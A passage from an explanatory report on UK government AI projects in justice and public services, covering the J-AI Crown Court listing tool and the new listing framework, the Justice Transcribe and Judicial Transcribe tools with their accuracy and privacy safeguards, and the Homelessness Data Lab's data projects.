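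The full response did cover AI. Hilborne (2026) reported in *Government to work with profession in reshaping criminal law market* that ministers had accepted several of Leveson's recommendations on it. They agreed that AI should make systems easier for criminal justice staff to use, help the police process evidence, improve CPS decision-making, and help courts with translation and transcription. Hilborne did not mention the legal assistants.

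Some of these recommendations overlap with what an assistant might do. For example, a tool that helps a prosecutor analyse a file could fall under CPS decision-making. But accepting a general recommendation does not commit the ministry to the product Lammy announced. It is unclear whether Norris still plans a separate legal assistant, has folded the idea into other projects or has given it less priority.

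In early October, the government abandoned its plan to remove juries from cases likely to lead to a prison sentence of less than three years. Ministers had presented the plan as a way to reduce the backlog, so they are still under pressure to find savings and now depend more on extra court capacity and efficiency.

As of early December 2026, the ministry does not appear to have announced a supplier, budget, trial court or start date for the assistants. Norris could fund their development, but the ministry alone could not authorise judges to use them. Under the October statement, the judiciary's steering group would first have to examine the product and its proposed uses.

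## The AI tool for scheduling Crown Court cases

The Ministry of Justice is also developing an AI tool to help judges and court staff with listing, the process of deciding when and where a case is heard and by which judge. Lammy called the tool J-AI when he announced it in February 2026, more than three months before London Tech Week. The tool does not decide guilt or sentence, but a listing mistake could still send witnesses home or keep a defendant in prison longer before trial.

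### How a case gets a trial date

In each Crown Court centre, a senior judge called the Resident Judge is responsible for listing. Listing officers, who work for HMCTS, run the lists from day to day. Lammy says in *We are calling time on the justice system of the past* that they often have only basic spreadsheets to work with. Lawyers for both sides tell the court how long they expect the trial to last and which witnesses they need.

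Judges control listing because the timing of a trial can affect its fairness. Witnesses forget things, and a defendant in custody may spend months in prison before a verdict. If ministers chose which cases came first, they could hurry popular prosecutions and delay embarrassing ones. Lammy told MPs in March that listing was "rightly a matter for the judiciary" (Hansard, *National Listing Framework*, 2026).

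Until October 2026, courts largely followed their own local practices. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *A new approach to criminal listing* (2026) acknowledges that similar cases were sometimes handled differently only out of habit. Common terms such as "floater", usually a trial waiting for any free courtroom, meant different things in different courts. In the Criminal Bar Association's *Consultation Criminal Courts Listing CBA Response* (2026), barristers complained of slow replies from some listing offices and inconsistent local rules on appearing by video.

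### Why trials don't go ahead

Many of the causes lie outside the listing office. According to Rowe's *Inefficiency in courts ‘deepening’*, Leveson's review of the criminal courts named delays in preparing cases, bringing prisoners to court, and providing interpreters and pre-sentence reports. A defendant may also plead guilty on the morning of the trial, which finishes the main part of the case but can leave a courtroom empty at short notice.

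Courts therefore sometimes book more trials than they can hear. Suppose each trial has a one-in-four chance of falling through on the day. If a court books one trial per courtroom, each room will be empty 25% of the time. If it books two, each room will be empty only about 6% of the time, but 56% of the time both trials will be ready and the court will have to turn one away. Better predictions would let the court fill more rooms without turning away as many trials.

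Sometimes the listing system causes the delay. CaseMine's *R v PBN & Ors* describes a Court of Appeal ruling on a case that had appeared several times in two-week "warned lists". A trial on such a list may start at any point in the fortnight. The case was not effectively listed for trial until August 2025, almost six years after the alleged incident. The Court of Appeal refused to blame prosecutors for the effects of a system that judges had chosen and managed.

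### The Leveson review and the National Listing Framework

Part 2 of the review appeared on 4 February 2026. In recommendation 92, Leveson called for a national framework with consistent terms and a definitive list of factors for deciding which cases come first, each with an "objective weighting". He wanted programmers to be able to turn it readily into a digital tool. Recommendations 94 and 95 were to use new technology, including AI, for scheduling. According to Lexis+, Leveson wanted a national scheduling tool built into the Common Platform, the courts' case management system.

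Lammy responded on 24 February in a written statement, UK Parliament's *Court Modernisation* (2026). He supported recommendation 92, announced that the Lady Chief Justice would publish the framework, and described the AI tool as part of a move from "pen and paper" to national digital listing.

The Judiciary of England and Wales' *Practice Direction on Listing in the Criminal Courts* (2026), published on 6 July, sets out the framework, which took effect on 1 October. Judges must now prioritise cases by the "human impact of delay", meaning the effect of delay on the people involved and on the fairness of the proceedings. In the Crown Court, the judge puts each case into one of seven tiers, usually at the first substantive hearing, called the plea and trial preparation hearing.

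| Tier | Main types of case | Usual trial date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any case involving a death, or a person so vulnerable that delay would have an exceptional impact | Fixed |
| 2 | Evidence that depends on witnesses' memories or may deteriorate; most sexual offences; trials of more than five days | Fixed |
| 3 | Other cases that need evidence from ordinary witnesses | Flexible |
| 4 | Mainly police or documentary evidence | Flexible |
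| 5 to 7 | Cases for a High Court judge, terrorism and economic crime | Fixed |

A fixed date means the court is highly confident that it will have a judge and a courtroom that day. A flexible trial may start at any time within a period of up to a week, half the length of the old warned lists.

Sackman, the courts minister, said in July that the framework would prioritise rape cases, according to New Law Journal's *New national approach to listing set for October* (2026). That is only partly true. Rape cases will normally be in tier 2, along with many other kinds of trial, and can go lower if the evidence is mostly digital or documentary. A case in a higher tier also doesn't automatically displace another from the list. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *Judicial Guidance on Listing Decisions at the Plea and Trial Preparation Hearing* (2026) requires judges to weigh the effects on both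 trials before moving one to make room for the other.

The judiciary divided the factors into primary and secondary but did not give them the numerical weights Leveson had wanted. Without weights, listing is harder to automate. Software can calculate whether a trial will last more than five days, but deciding whether delay would have an "exceptional impact" on a frightened witness requires judgement. The omission was probably deliberate, since the judiciary stresses in its overview that the framework does not reduce judges' decisions to an "automated process".

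The framework could still make J-AI more useful. It allows the Senior Presiding Judge, who oversees listing nationally, to require lawyers to supply information in a standard digital form, which would give the tool more consistent data.

### What J-AI does

Lammy gave J-AI three tasks: flag cases that may need the court to act, estimate how long each case will take, and find opportunities to list additional cases. In June, the UK government described a tool that would identify trial-ready cases and group similar hearings. It did not use the name J-AI, but the tool is almost certainly the same one.

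The tool is based on technology that the NHS uses to cut waiting times. Hospitals have a similar scheduling problem, since patients cancel and operations overrun. But a trial is harder to rearrange than most operations, because it needs a judge, a jury, two sets of lawyers, the defendant and the witnesses to be available at the same time.

Lammy said J-AI would process "all the information and data available to the judiciary", which could mean anything from charges and hearing dates to full case files. The ministry has not said which data the tool uses, what kind of AI it is or who supplied the technology. These details matter because a model that predicts trial lengths from past cases has different weaknesses from one that reads witness statements.

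Under the framework, the judge still decides a case's tier, whether it gets a fixed date, whether the same judge should handle it throughout, and whether to change any of this later. Listing officers carry out these decisions. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *Guidance for Listing Officers and HMCTS Staff* (2026) asks each court to set out which decisions officers may make and which they must refer to a judge. J-AI is supposed to inform judges and listing officers, so its suggestions should have no effect until someone accepts them.

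### An invented court list

Suppose a small Crown Court has one courtroom free for trials one week. It has booked a rape trial and a burglary trial that week, and a drugs trial is due two weeks later. All the figures and flags below are invented.

| Case | Tier and date | Lawyers' estimate | J-AI's estimate | J-AI's flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rape | Tier 2, fixed for Monday | 3 days | 4 days | Ready |
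| Burglary | Tier 3, flexible, same week | 2 days | 2 days | Forensic report missing |
| Drugs | Tier 4, flexible, two weeks later | 1 day | 1 day | Ready |

The lawyers estimate that the first two trials will fill the five days exactly. The court publishes these trials in its Advance List four weeks before the trial week.

1. In the following week, court staff meet prosecutors and the staff who look after witnesses, to check which trials are likely to go ahead. J-AI has flagged the missing report and the longer estimate for the rape trial.
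2. The listing officer asks about the report, and the prosecutor says it will take another five weeks. The burglary trial cannot go ahead that week, however long the rape trial lasts.
3. J-AI suggests moving the drugs trial to the Friday. The officer checks that the lawyers and police witnesses are free.
4. The judge hears from both sides in the burglary case, postpones the trial and sets a deadline for the report. The judge also approves the new date for the drugs trial.
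5. Two weeks before the trial week, the court publishes its Firm List, with the rape trial from Monday to Thursday and the drugs trial on Friday.

With the tool, the court hears two trials instead of one. Without it, the burglary victim might have come to court on Thursday only to be sent home, and the courtroom would have been empty on Friday. But a good listing officer might have spotted the missing report anyway, so the tool's benefit is limited to problems that staff would have missed or found too late.

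The result also depends on what people have recorded. If the burglary victim is 88 and losing her memory, the judge might put the case in tier 2 and press for the report much sooner. But if nobody has told the court, J-AI will treat the case as an ordinary burglary.

J-AI's other task, grouping similar hearings, could support "Blitz courts", which hear many cases of the same kind over a short period. In February the Ministry of Justice planned to start these in London in April, beginning with cases of assault on emergency workers. According to the ministry's *Deputy Prime Minister sets out vision for the justice system* (2026), defendants may plead guilty earlier when their trials are close, and courts are less likely to lose time to late cancellations.

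### The pilots at Preston and Isleworth

Lammy said in a written statement that pilots had begun at Preston Crown Court in Lancashire and Isleworth Crown Court in west London. In his speech the same day he said only that the government "will pilot" the tool, and in June the ministry said judges were "already planning to use" it. The ministry has not explained the difference, but listing officers may have tried the tool first, with judges due to join them later.

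In late February an MP asked how the ministry would judge the pilot. Sackman (2026), in *HM Courts and Tribunals Service*, replied that it would look at how much administrative work listing cases took, how timely, consistent and accurate the listing was, how much work staff had to redo, and how court capacity was used. HMCTS would also ask staff and judges whether they found the tool easy to use and had confidence in it.

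These measures are sensible, but some give little information about delay. The tool could save listing officers an hour a day without bringing any trial forward. The ministry would learn more from counting the trials that start on the planned day. As with the legal assistants, it would also need to compare the two courts with similar ones that did not have the tool, especially because the new framework changed listing everywhere in October.

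Sackman expected to publish a full evaluation only if the project continued past this first stage, so if HMCTS dropped the tool, the public might never learn why. As of early December, no results from either court appear to be public, and the ministry has not announced the national rollout that Lammy promised if the pilot succeeded.

### Wrong flags and unequal waits

If a case is wrongly marked as ready, the witnesses arrive, the missing evidence comes to light and the judge postpones the trial, which wastes court time. Wrongly marking a case as unready does less visible damage, because the case just waits longer. The framework makes this second mistake more serious, since courts must not list a trial unless it is ready or they expect it to be ready by the trial date.

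Suppose J-AI checks 100 cases, of which 70 are ready, and correctly identifies 90% of the ready cases and 90% of the unready ones. It marks 66 cases as ready, but three of those are not. It marks 34 as unready, but seven of those are ready. A judge who postponed every case marked unready would be wrong about one time in five, even though the tool is 90% accurate. Court staff should check with the lawyers before acting on an "unready" result.

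The mistakes may affect some defendants more than others. An overstretched legal aid firm may be slow to send in its forms, so its clients' cases could look unready more often than those of better-staffed firms. Clients in custody would spend the extra wait in prison, and victims in the same cases would wait longer too.

Predicting guilty pleas would carry a further risk. Lady Chief Justice Carr told peers in June that AI might eventually predict which cases will "crack", or end without a full trial, Law Gazette reported. She said good listing officers already try to do this. If a court double-booked trials because the software predicted guilty pleas, defendants who still insisted on a trial would be more likely to find no courtroom free. The framework gives them some protection, because a judge must then hold a hearing and consider giving the case greater priority.

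None of Sackman's criteria covers whether particular groups of defendants or victims wait longer. To check this, HMCTS could compare the tool's errors by custody status, offence type, ethnicity and whether the defendant has a lawyer.

### The official responses and the case coordinators

In its July response to Leveson, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary confirmed that it was working with HMCTS to explore how AI could help judges, supported by listing officers, make listing decisions. It was also reviewing the courts' existing digital listing tools to standardise them. The response did not name J-AI or report on the pilots. Any new AI product must now also go through the judges' own approval process.

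The Ministry of Justice says the government's October response accepted most of the 180 recommendations, at least in principle. None of the AI recommendations that Hilborne lists as accepted is about scheduling cases. The ministry may still be waiting for the pilot results.

The government promised up to £5 million for specialist case coordinators in every Crown Court to find and fix problems before they delay a trial. They have delegated powers to do routine tasks that would otherwise take up a judge's time, such as extending deadlines, approving video links and appointing advocates to cross-examine witnesses.

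In the invented list, J-AI could flag the missing forensic report, while a coordinator could chase it. An earlier phone call might even have allowed the burglary trial to go ahead. Lammy called the results of a small pilot of the coordinators "promising" but gave no figures.

The £5 million is a small sum when spread across the Crown Court. England and Wales have 77 Crown Court centres, according to the Judiciary of England and Wales' *New Practice Direction on Listing will support criminal courts to prioritise cases*, so an even split would give each about £65,000. That might pay for one or two coordinators at each centre for a year, and the press release did not say how long the money had to last.

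### Whether better listing would cut the backlog

The government has not published an estimate of how much of the delay comes from poor scheduling and how much from shortages. In February, Lammy projected that the Crown Court backlog would reach about 200,000 cases by 2035 if the government did nothing, 174,000 with its extra investment, and 87,000 with its reforms. The 87,000 figure is out of date because it relied partly on limits to jury trials that the government has since dropped. Lammy also claimed that efficiency would help further, but he did not estimate by how much.

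Experts disagree about the main cause. According to Russell Webster, who writes about criminal justice, an Institute for Government report found that court inefficiency was probably the biggest contributor. Carr mainly blames years of underinvestment. Both could be right, since staff shortages and poorly maintained buildings also make courts inefficient. The Bar Council's *Leveson report address systemic criminal court inefficiency and stop wasting time* supported both better listing and better funding.

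A rough calculation suggests that small gains could matter. The backlog grew by fewer than 800 cases in the first half of 2026. If each of the 77 centres had finished two more cases a month, it would not have grown. That seems achievable with better listing. But Lammy warned in February that the backlog could rise from almost 80,000 to 116,000 by 2029 even with the new money. To prevent that, each centre would have to finish about 13 more cases a month. To return the backlog to its 2019 level of around 38,000, each centre would have to finish more than 500 extra cases, on top of keeping up with new ones.

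Removing the cap on sitting days gives courts more reason to use J-AI, because they now need to find cases that are ready to be heard on the extra days.

Crown Court cases also need usable courtrooms and people to work in them. The courts have a £1.3 billion maintenance backlog, according to Lexis+. Lammy promised almost £150 million for maintenance in the current financial year. At that rate, clearing the backlog would take nearly nine years, even if no new repairs were needed.

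Even when J-AI finds a free courtroom and a case that is ready, there may be no barrister to take it. In October, the government agreed in principle to review legal aid fees every year from 2027 and to help pay for duty solicitors' training. But Hilborne reported that the training money and grants for new criminal solicitors would depend on the next spending review.

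## Justice Transcribe in probation and the tribunals

The Crown Court tools are still plans or pilots, but probation officers across England and Wales have used Justice Transcribe since early 2026. It transcribes their conversations with offenders and drafts summaries.

The Ministry of Justice developed the tool under its three-year *AI action plan for justice*, which it published on 31 July 2025. The plan has three priorities: better governance and infrastructure, AI in everyday justice work, and investment in staff and outside partners. According to the Justice AI Unit's *Building a faster, fairer, and more accessible system with AI*, the ministry was to lay the foundations in the first year, expand what worked in the second, and use AI across the whole system in the third.

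Probation was an obvious place to start because an independent review of sentencing had recommended AI note-taking in May 2025, so that officers could spend more time building relationships with the people they supervise. The Sentencing Act 2026 then gave the probation service more work by increasing the use of sentences served in the community.

### From conversation to case record

A supervision meeting reaches the person's file in four steps:

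1. The officer records the conversation.
2. Speech recognition software turns the recording into a written transcript.
3. AI condenses the transcript into a structured summary.
4. The officer should check the summary, correct it and add it to the case record.

Mistakes can enter at the second or third step. Suppose a man under a restraining order tells his officer, "I never went to her flat." If the software misses the word "never", the transcript will contain a confession to a crime. The summary could be wrong even if the transcript is perfect. He might say he is worried about losing his job, and the summary might record that he has lost it.

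An officer who reads the draft straight after the meeting would probably notice either mistake, but one who reads ten drafts at the end of the day might not. Omissions are also dangerous, because the service might not act on a threat against a former partner if the summary leaves it out.

The Ministry of Justice describes the officer's check most clearly for pre-sentence reports, which help judges and magistrates choose a sentence. Probation staff are testing a version of the tool for this newer use, according to the ministry's *AI Action Plan Explorer*, an online progress report. The tool drafts interview notes "for practitioners to review and refine", and practitioners check the whole report before submitting it. The ministry's entry on ordinary supervision meetings does not describe a similar check.

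A mistake the officer misses can affect later decisions. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Probation*, a paper for the probation inspectorate by McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues (2026), the service's case management system, nDelius, now has an AI search function that finds notes with a similar meaning even if the wording differs. A new officer who searched the man's file for contact with his former partner could find the false confession months later and would have no memory of the meeting to check it against.

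### The trials

The first pilots were in Kent, Surrey, Sussex and Wales. The Justice AI Unit's *Speech AI* reports that note-taking time fell by 75% and that staff rated the tool 4.5 out of 5. One officer described having ten appointments in a day and, for the first time, finishing all the notes before going home at 8pm.

The Unit did not say how many officers took part or how it measured their time, and it gave no results for a comparison group without the tool. The 75% figure may therefore come from a few keen volunteers. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues cite a later reported figure of 50%, which is still a large reduction.

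The ministry extended the tool to 1,000 officers in October 2025 (So, 2025, *UK justice ministry to implement AI-powered transcription tool for offender conversations*). The national rollout followed in February and March 2026, according to Scottish Legal News. It had been complete for more than two months when Lammy announced at London Tech Week that every probation officer had the tool.

Lammy also claimed that the trials had saved 25,000 hours by transcribing more than 150,000 meetings. The Ministry of Justice's *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026) explains that officials estimated the hours rather than measuring them, by assuming that each meeting saved ten minutes. They call this a "broad operational assumption" and warn that the result is only illustrative because it ignores differences in the length and type of meeting, in how officers work and in the quality of the summaries.

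Ten minutes is plausible. If that is half the usual note-taking time, officers used to spend 20 minutes writing up each meeting, or about 13 minutes if it is 75%. But officials have not published timings that would confirm either figure.

### Checking the forecast

In June, the Ministry of Justice forecast that Justice Transcribe could free up "18,750 calendar days" a year, or 450,000 hours at 24 hours a day. It had given the same total in a data release the day before, and described it as a modelled estimate rather than a measure of time saved.

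The forecast of 18,750 days is confusing because it counts 24-hour days rather than working days. It equals 60,000 working days of 7.5 hours, or 450,000 hours. A reader who took the 18,750 to be working days would get only 140,625 hours.

At ten minutes a meeting, 450,000 hours requires 2.7 million meetings a year, while 140,625 hours requires 843,750. The ministry's running totals show how many meetings officers have actually summarised with the tool since 7 October 2025:

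| Date in 2026 | Meetings so far | Hours saved, at ten minutes each | Meetings a day since the previous total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February | 150,000 | 25,000 | 1,200 |
| 2 June | 800,000 | 133,000 | 5,900 |
| 29 July | 1.2 million | 200,000 | 7,000 |
| 14 September | 1.5 million | 250,000 | 6,400 |

The totals are rounded down, so the daily rates are approximate. Between 2 June and 14 September, officers summarised about 700,000 meetings, or roughly 2.5 million a year. This annual rate is about 9% below the 2.7 million needed to meet the forecast, though the period included the summer holidays. It is almost three times the 843,750 meetings implied by the working-day reading.

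The ministry's assumption about use therefore looks reasonable, and most of the doubt is about whether the tool saves ten minutes per meeting. At the summer's rate of use, it would save about 410,000 hours a year at ten minutes per meeting, but only 205,000 at five. In its August release, the Ministry of Justice repeated the ten-minute figure and the warning, although officers had by then used the tool in more than a million meetings.

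The saving per officer is modest. The ministry has equipped more than 12,000 officers, so a saving of 450,000 hours would give each about 37.5 hours a year, or one working week. The summer figures also imply only about four summarised meetings per officer per week. Some officers may rarely use the tool, or use it only for longer meetings, but the ministry's releases do not give the total number of probation meetings needed to check this.

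Officers who use the tool seem to like it. By 2 June they had submitted more than 63,000 reviews in the app, with an average rating of 4.7 out of 5. The ministry cautions that the reviews were voluntary and may not represent all users. The ratings also do not measure accuracy, since an officer who has not noticed a mistake may still give the tool five stars.

In October, the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits public spending, published *Productivity improvement*, a case study of the rollout. Scottish Legal News reported that staff said they spent less time on notes, produced better records and engaged more effectively with the people they supervise. The case study also gave the 450,000-hour estimate, but it is a practical example for other public bodies, not an NAO value-for-money report, so it should not count as an audit of the savings.

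### What happens to the saved time

The ministry wants officers to use the time saved to monitor offenders and support their rehabilitation. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues warn against assuming that they will. Taking notes by hand may help an officer engage with the offender, and checking the AI's work may become a new task.

The extra work can also fall on other staff. In a trial at Hertfordshire Constabulary, officers saved time by using AI to draft witness statements. But the police and prosecutors then had to disclose every version of each statement, which created more work for disclosure staff. Probation could face a similar problem if it keeps a recording, a transcript, a draft summary and a corrected note, and someone later disputes what was said.

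Another risk is that managers will use the time saved to give officers more cases. That might be sensible, given the pressure on the service, but officers would then not have longer with each person. To find out whether this happens, the ministry would have to record how officers spend their days as well as how quickly they write notes.

### The Immigration and Asylum Chamber

The judges' version of the tool, Judicial Transcribe, began in the Immigration and Asylum Chamber, which hears appeals against Home Office decisions on asylum and immigration. Judges there usually have to take notes of the evidence while questioning witnesses and listening to the arguments.

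The tool transcribes the evidence, the arguments and any decision the judge gives aloud. It then organises the text into case notes and hearing documents, which the judge can use when writing the decision. Sackman (2026, *Criminal Proceedings*) told Parliament in January that the pilot was exploring how transcription could help judges prepare and write decisions. Under the judiciary's rules, the judge must verify anything the AI produces.

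HMCTS had tested the technology in the chamber at the start of 2025. Sackman said the results showed "strong accuracy". The Justice AI Unit's *Justice Transcribe in Courts* later listed three "pilot signals": less note-taking by hand, faster production of documents and more time for judges to engage with the people in front of them. The Unit gave no figures for these, and no error rate from either exercise appears to be public.

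The Ministry of Justice has nevertheless gone ahead with the tool, reporting a national rollout across the chamber after a trial that was still running in June. It had good reason to hurry. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reported a record backlog of 104,400 asylum appeals, nearly double the number a year earlier.

Small mistakes matter in asylum cases because many people who flee persecution have little evidence beyond their own account, and judges look at whether that account is consistent. Suppose a woman says in her written statement that soldiers held her for 15 days and repeats this to the tribunal, but the software records 50. A judge working from the transcript might conclude that she had changed her story and disbelieve the rest of it.

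The judge could avoid this by checking the transcript against the recording or handwritten notes. But the tool is meant to reduce handwritten notes, which removes one of those checks. The mistake could also be hard to correct later, because the woman's lawyer would have to discover that the transcript was wrong, and a further appeal normally requires an error of law.

Interpreters make the problem harder. If the tool transcribes only the English spoken in the room, it records the interpreter's version of the woman's words. Even a perfect transcript would then preserve any mistake by the interpreter, and might give it more authority than a judge's rough notes would. Any test of accuracy in this chamber should report interpreted hearings separately.

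### How AI transcripts go wrong

Much of the independent evidence comes from social work, where officials also write records that can change people's lives. In February 2026, the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI's effects on society, published a study of transcription tools in 17 local authorities in England and Scotland. The researchers did 39 interviews with frontline social workers and senior managers, according to Government Transformation's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges caution over AI scribe use in social care*.

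Social workers accepted full responsibility for what the tools produced, but their views varied widely on how reliable the tools were and what human checking meant. The researchers concluded that the tools create new ways for official records to misrepresent people's experiences. However, Parker (2026) accepted in *Scribe and prejudice?*, written for the institute, that the tools could allow social workers to spend considerably more time with the people in their care.

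Interviews can show how mistakes happen but not how often, and the study did not cover Justice Transcribe. Still, the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* found "many resonances with probation" in it. In both jobs, busy staff write about people who have little power to correct the record.

Invented passages are the most worrying mistakes because they can read as smoothly as the rest of the transcript. In September the legal charity JUSTICE warned that some tools used in social work fill gaps left by silence or poor audio. Its deputy legal director, Ellen Lefley, called this a hallucination risk built in "as a design choice", according to Legal Futures' *Family justice “at risk from AI transcription tools”*. She did not say that Justice Transcribe does this.

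A 2023 experiment shows how harmful such invented text can be. Researchers ran more than 13,000 short audio clips through Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, in April and again in May, and looked for text that changed between the two runs. Of the clips, 7,805 came from people without a speech disorder and 5,335 from people with aphasia, which affects the ability to use language.

According to The Freelance's *Don't Whisper it*, 38% of the inventions (not of all the clips) were harmful, for example because they described violence or made false associations. Speech recognition has improved since 2023, and it is unclear whether Justice Transcribe uses Whisper. The experiment is better evidence of what kind of mistake to look for than of how many the ministry's tool makes.

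Even a low error rate would matter at the scale of the probation service. If one summary in 100 contained a serious mistake and officers caught nine in ten of those mistakes, 1,500 people could have a serious mistake in their files after 1.5 million meetings.

A tool with good average accuracy might still work poorly for people with strong regional accents, speech difficulties or English as a second language. The ministry's data releases give no error rate for any of these groups, or for users as a whole.

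The ministry has responded to these concerns by pointing to its tests. When an MP asked in January how staff would identify, challenge and correct errors in AI transcripts of criminal proceedings, Sackman cited the "strong accuracy" found in the immigration chamber. In April, the ministry announced a study of whether Justice Transcribe could produce official transcripts of Crown Court hearings, which outside contractors now supply.

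That study could provide the missing evidence, because the UK government said it would compare the tool with the accuracy standards required of court transcripts. No results appear to be public. Even if the tool proves accurate in a courtroom, where people mostly speak in turn, it may be less accurate in a noisy probation office. The Law Society Gazette reported that victims may have to pay hundreds or even thousands of pounds for a transcript, and that they would get machine-made ones free if the scheme succeeded.

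### Safeguards for the people recorded

People on probation cannot easily refuse to be recorded, because they must attend their appointments and may fear that objecting will look like a failure to cooperate. Their agreement is hardly free, so clear information and a way to correct mistakes matter more than a consent form.

| Safeguard | What is public about Justice Transcribe in probation |
|---|---|
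| Notice | A general probation privacy notice; apparently none for this tool |
| Consent | Unclear whether a person can refuse |
| Retention | No period for recordings or transcripts found in the ministry's descriptions of the tool |
| Human checking | Described for the pre-sentence report pilot |
| Data protection impact assessment | The law does not require publication |
| Transparency record | In progress |

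According to the general notice from HMPPS, the prison and probation service, the ministry is the controller of the personal data and uses it to carry out sentences and rehabilitate people. The notice covers the purpose of the recordings, but someone reading it would not learn how AI turns their words into a case note.

The Scottish Children's Reporter Administration (SCRA), which decides whether children need to go before a children's hearing, gives more detail about a similar AI tool that it uses to take witness statements. Its *Beam Notes* (2026) tells witnesses that SCRA will not keep the audio, that the supplier will delete its copies after a week, and that the statement will normally stay on file until the child's 19th birthday. If the statement is going to court, the witness can review and sign it first.

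The review is especially useful because the person who spoke is well placed to notice a false sentence. Probation officers could add a similar check by reading the main points back at the end of a meeting. This would take some of the ten minutes, but would also catch misunderstandings unrelated to AI.

Deleting the audio is a harder choice. It protects people's privacy, since the recordings may contain details of their health, families and crimes, but without the recording nobody can prove that a transcript is wrong. Lefley called early deletion "potentially a fatal flaw" in the safeguards for court cases. Brett Dixon, vice-president of the Law Society, also wants the government to keep recordings so that people can check accuracy, New Law Journal reported. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the audio securely until the deadline for challenging the record has passed.

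The transparency record for Justice Transcribe is overdue. Government policy requires a record from the pilot stage for any tool it covers, and the ministry evidently accepts that it covers Justice Transcribe. In its progress report, the ministry marks some tools, such as Copilot, as needing no record, but lists the records for Justice Transcribe, Judicial Transcribe and the pre-sentence report pilot as "in progress". The report includes figures up to 14 September, so the record was still unfinished about six months after the tool had reached every probation officer. A completed record should explain how the tool works, what data it uses, who checks its output and which impact assessments the ministry has carried out.

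## The Homelessness Data Lab

The Homelessness Data Lab is at a much earlier stage than Justice Transcribe. Homewards runs the lab with LandAid and Salesforce, as a partnership of more than 25 organisations. The partners plan to test short projects in the six Homewards locations: Aberdeen; Bournemouth, Christchurch and Poole; Lambeth; Newport; Northern Ireland; and Sheffield.

Homewards argues that many people show clear warning signs long before they become homeless. A family might fall behind on the rent, then miss a phone bill, then see a doctor about stress. The landlord, the phone company and the surgery each see one sign, and nobody puts them together until the family asks the council for emergency housing.

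LandAid gives the projects four aims: better coordination between frontline services, faster responses, a better understanding of why people become homeless, and better signposting to support at the first signs of trouble. Not all of these aims require prediction. For example, a charity and a council could respond faster just by sharing a referral form.

### What the partners bring

Salesforce has the clearest role. It contributed technical expertise and staff time to help set up the Lab. Technology Magazine's *Prince William launches UK’s first Homelessness Data Lab* reports that the company will also provide cloud technology and data mining (searching large datasets for patterns). When Homewards began, Salesforce promised the six locations skills, resources and investment.

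NatWest can recognise signs of financial trouble in customers' accounts and already supplies anonymised account data for research, but the launch statements do not commit it to giving the Lab any customer data. According to IBTimes UK's *Prince William Homelessness Battle*, Solange Chamberlain, who runs NatWest's retail bank, gave a more modest example at the launch: customers without a fixed address can now tell the bank that they don't have one.

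Bloomberg's role is most visible in the work of Bloomberg Associates, a philanthropic consultancy that advises city governments and is working on council data in Lambeth and Aberdeen. One of its principals, Linda Gibbs, spoke at the launch. LandAid says only that the mobile phone company VodafoneThree and the consultancy Accenture will help to develop projects. Presumably, VodafoneThree could spot missed bills and Accenture could build data systems.

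The charities Crisis, Centrepoint and Homeless Link bring experience of working with homeless people, and the Centre for Homelessness Impact brings research on what prevents homelessness. Computer Weekly's *Prince William charity and Salesforce set up data lab to tackle homelessness* also names the Community Action Network, the housing ministry and local authorities among those involved.

### The projects

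In June, LandAid and the Royal Foundation announced aims rather than individual projects. Five entrepreneurs were due to pitch ideas at London Tech Week for preventing homelessness with data. In *Homewards brings homelessness prevention to London Tech Week 2026* (2026), the Royal Foundation also promised demonstrations of projects that partners were already piloting.

The local action plans that Homewards published in January for Lambeth, Aberdeen and Sheffield each include a project to analyse council data. The Sheffield plan lists the Lab separately, as a "new taskforce" that Homewards was still setting up with LandAid (Homewards, 2026). It is therefore unclear whether the partners count the council projects as part of the Lab, but the projects are the best available examples of its approach.

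| Activity | Data | Identifies individuals? | Method | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lambeth, Aberdeen and Sheffield data projects | Records from council services and, in Aberdeen, other support services | Yes, if the councils use the results to target help | Pattern analysis; no AI specified | Pilots planned for 2026 |
| Aberdeen's "Ask and Act" software | Answers people give to professionals | Yes | No AI specified | In development |
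| Salesforce's agents with Homeless Link | Not specified; probably client records | Probably | AI | Announced in June |
| Economic Wellbeing Explorer | Anonymised NatWest accounts | No | Ordinary statistics | Running, but not announced as a Lab project |

In the Lambeth project, the council, Bloomberg Associates and a firm called Social Data Analytics will first study how people used services before they became homeless, then direct help to residents who show similar patterns (Homewards, 2026). For example, if many of those people had asked to delay their council tax and moved their children to a new school in the same six months, the council could look for other families who had done both.

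The work will focus on lone parents in temporary accommodation, who make up 57% of households there. English law already treats most families in temporary accommodation as homeless, so analysts will presumably study their histories in order to help other families early. The plan also includes a "preventative database" to show which families are most likely to become homeless.

Aberdeen is working with the same two organisations on a similar project. Homewards (2026) notes in the city's plan that many people at risk contact the council or other services first, but that those services often miss the chance to help. Sheffield's council is more tentative and will identify people who seem to be at risk before considering whether to use the results to target support.

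A 2025 Scottish law will require certain public bodies to ask people about their housing and act if there is a problem. Aberdeen City Council is leading work on "Ask and Act" software, which is meant to help staff who are not housing specialists, such as nurses or teachers, recognise the signs and guide people to the right service. The council hopes to pilot it with at least three public bodies.

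Asking people directly has an advantage over searching their records, because they know the information is being collected and can explain it. Homewards also supports school surveys in Aberdeen and Sheffield to identify pupils at risk, and plans a similar survey of staff at ten Lambeth employers.

### Maps of areas and lists of people

The Economic Wellbeing Explorer is a map of where hardship is rising, which is far less intrusive than a list of families to contact. Smart Data Foundry, a data organisation in Edinburgh, builds the map from five million NatWest current accounts.

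One of its measures is the share of people who get at least 20% of their income from means-tested benefits. In March 2026 that was 9.36% in South East Wales, the region that includes Newport, up 2.11 percentage points in two years (FinTech Scotland's *Benefits reliance rising in every region of Great Britain* (2026)). Newport's council could use a local version of the map to decide where to open a debt advice centre, but not to find out which households were in trouble. The data covers only Great Britain, so it would not help Homewards in Northern Ireland.

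Public bodies, charities, researchers and journalists can register to use the Explorer. DIGIT reported at the Explorer's launch that national and regional figures are free, but figures for councils and smaller areas require a subscription.

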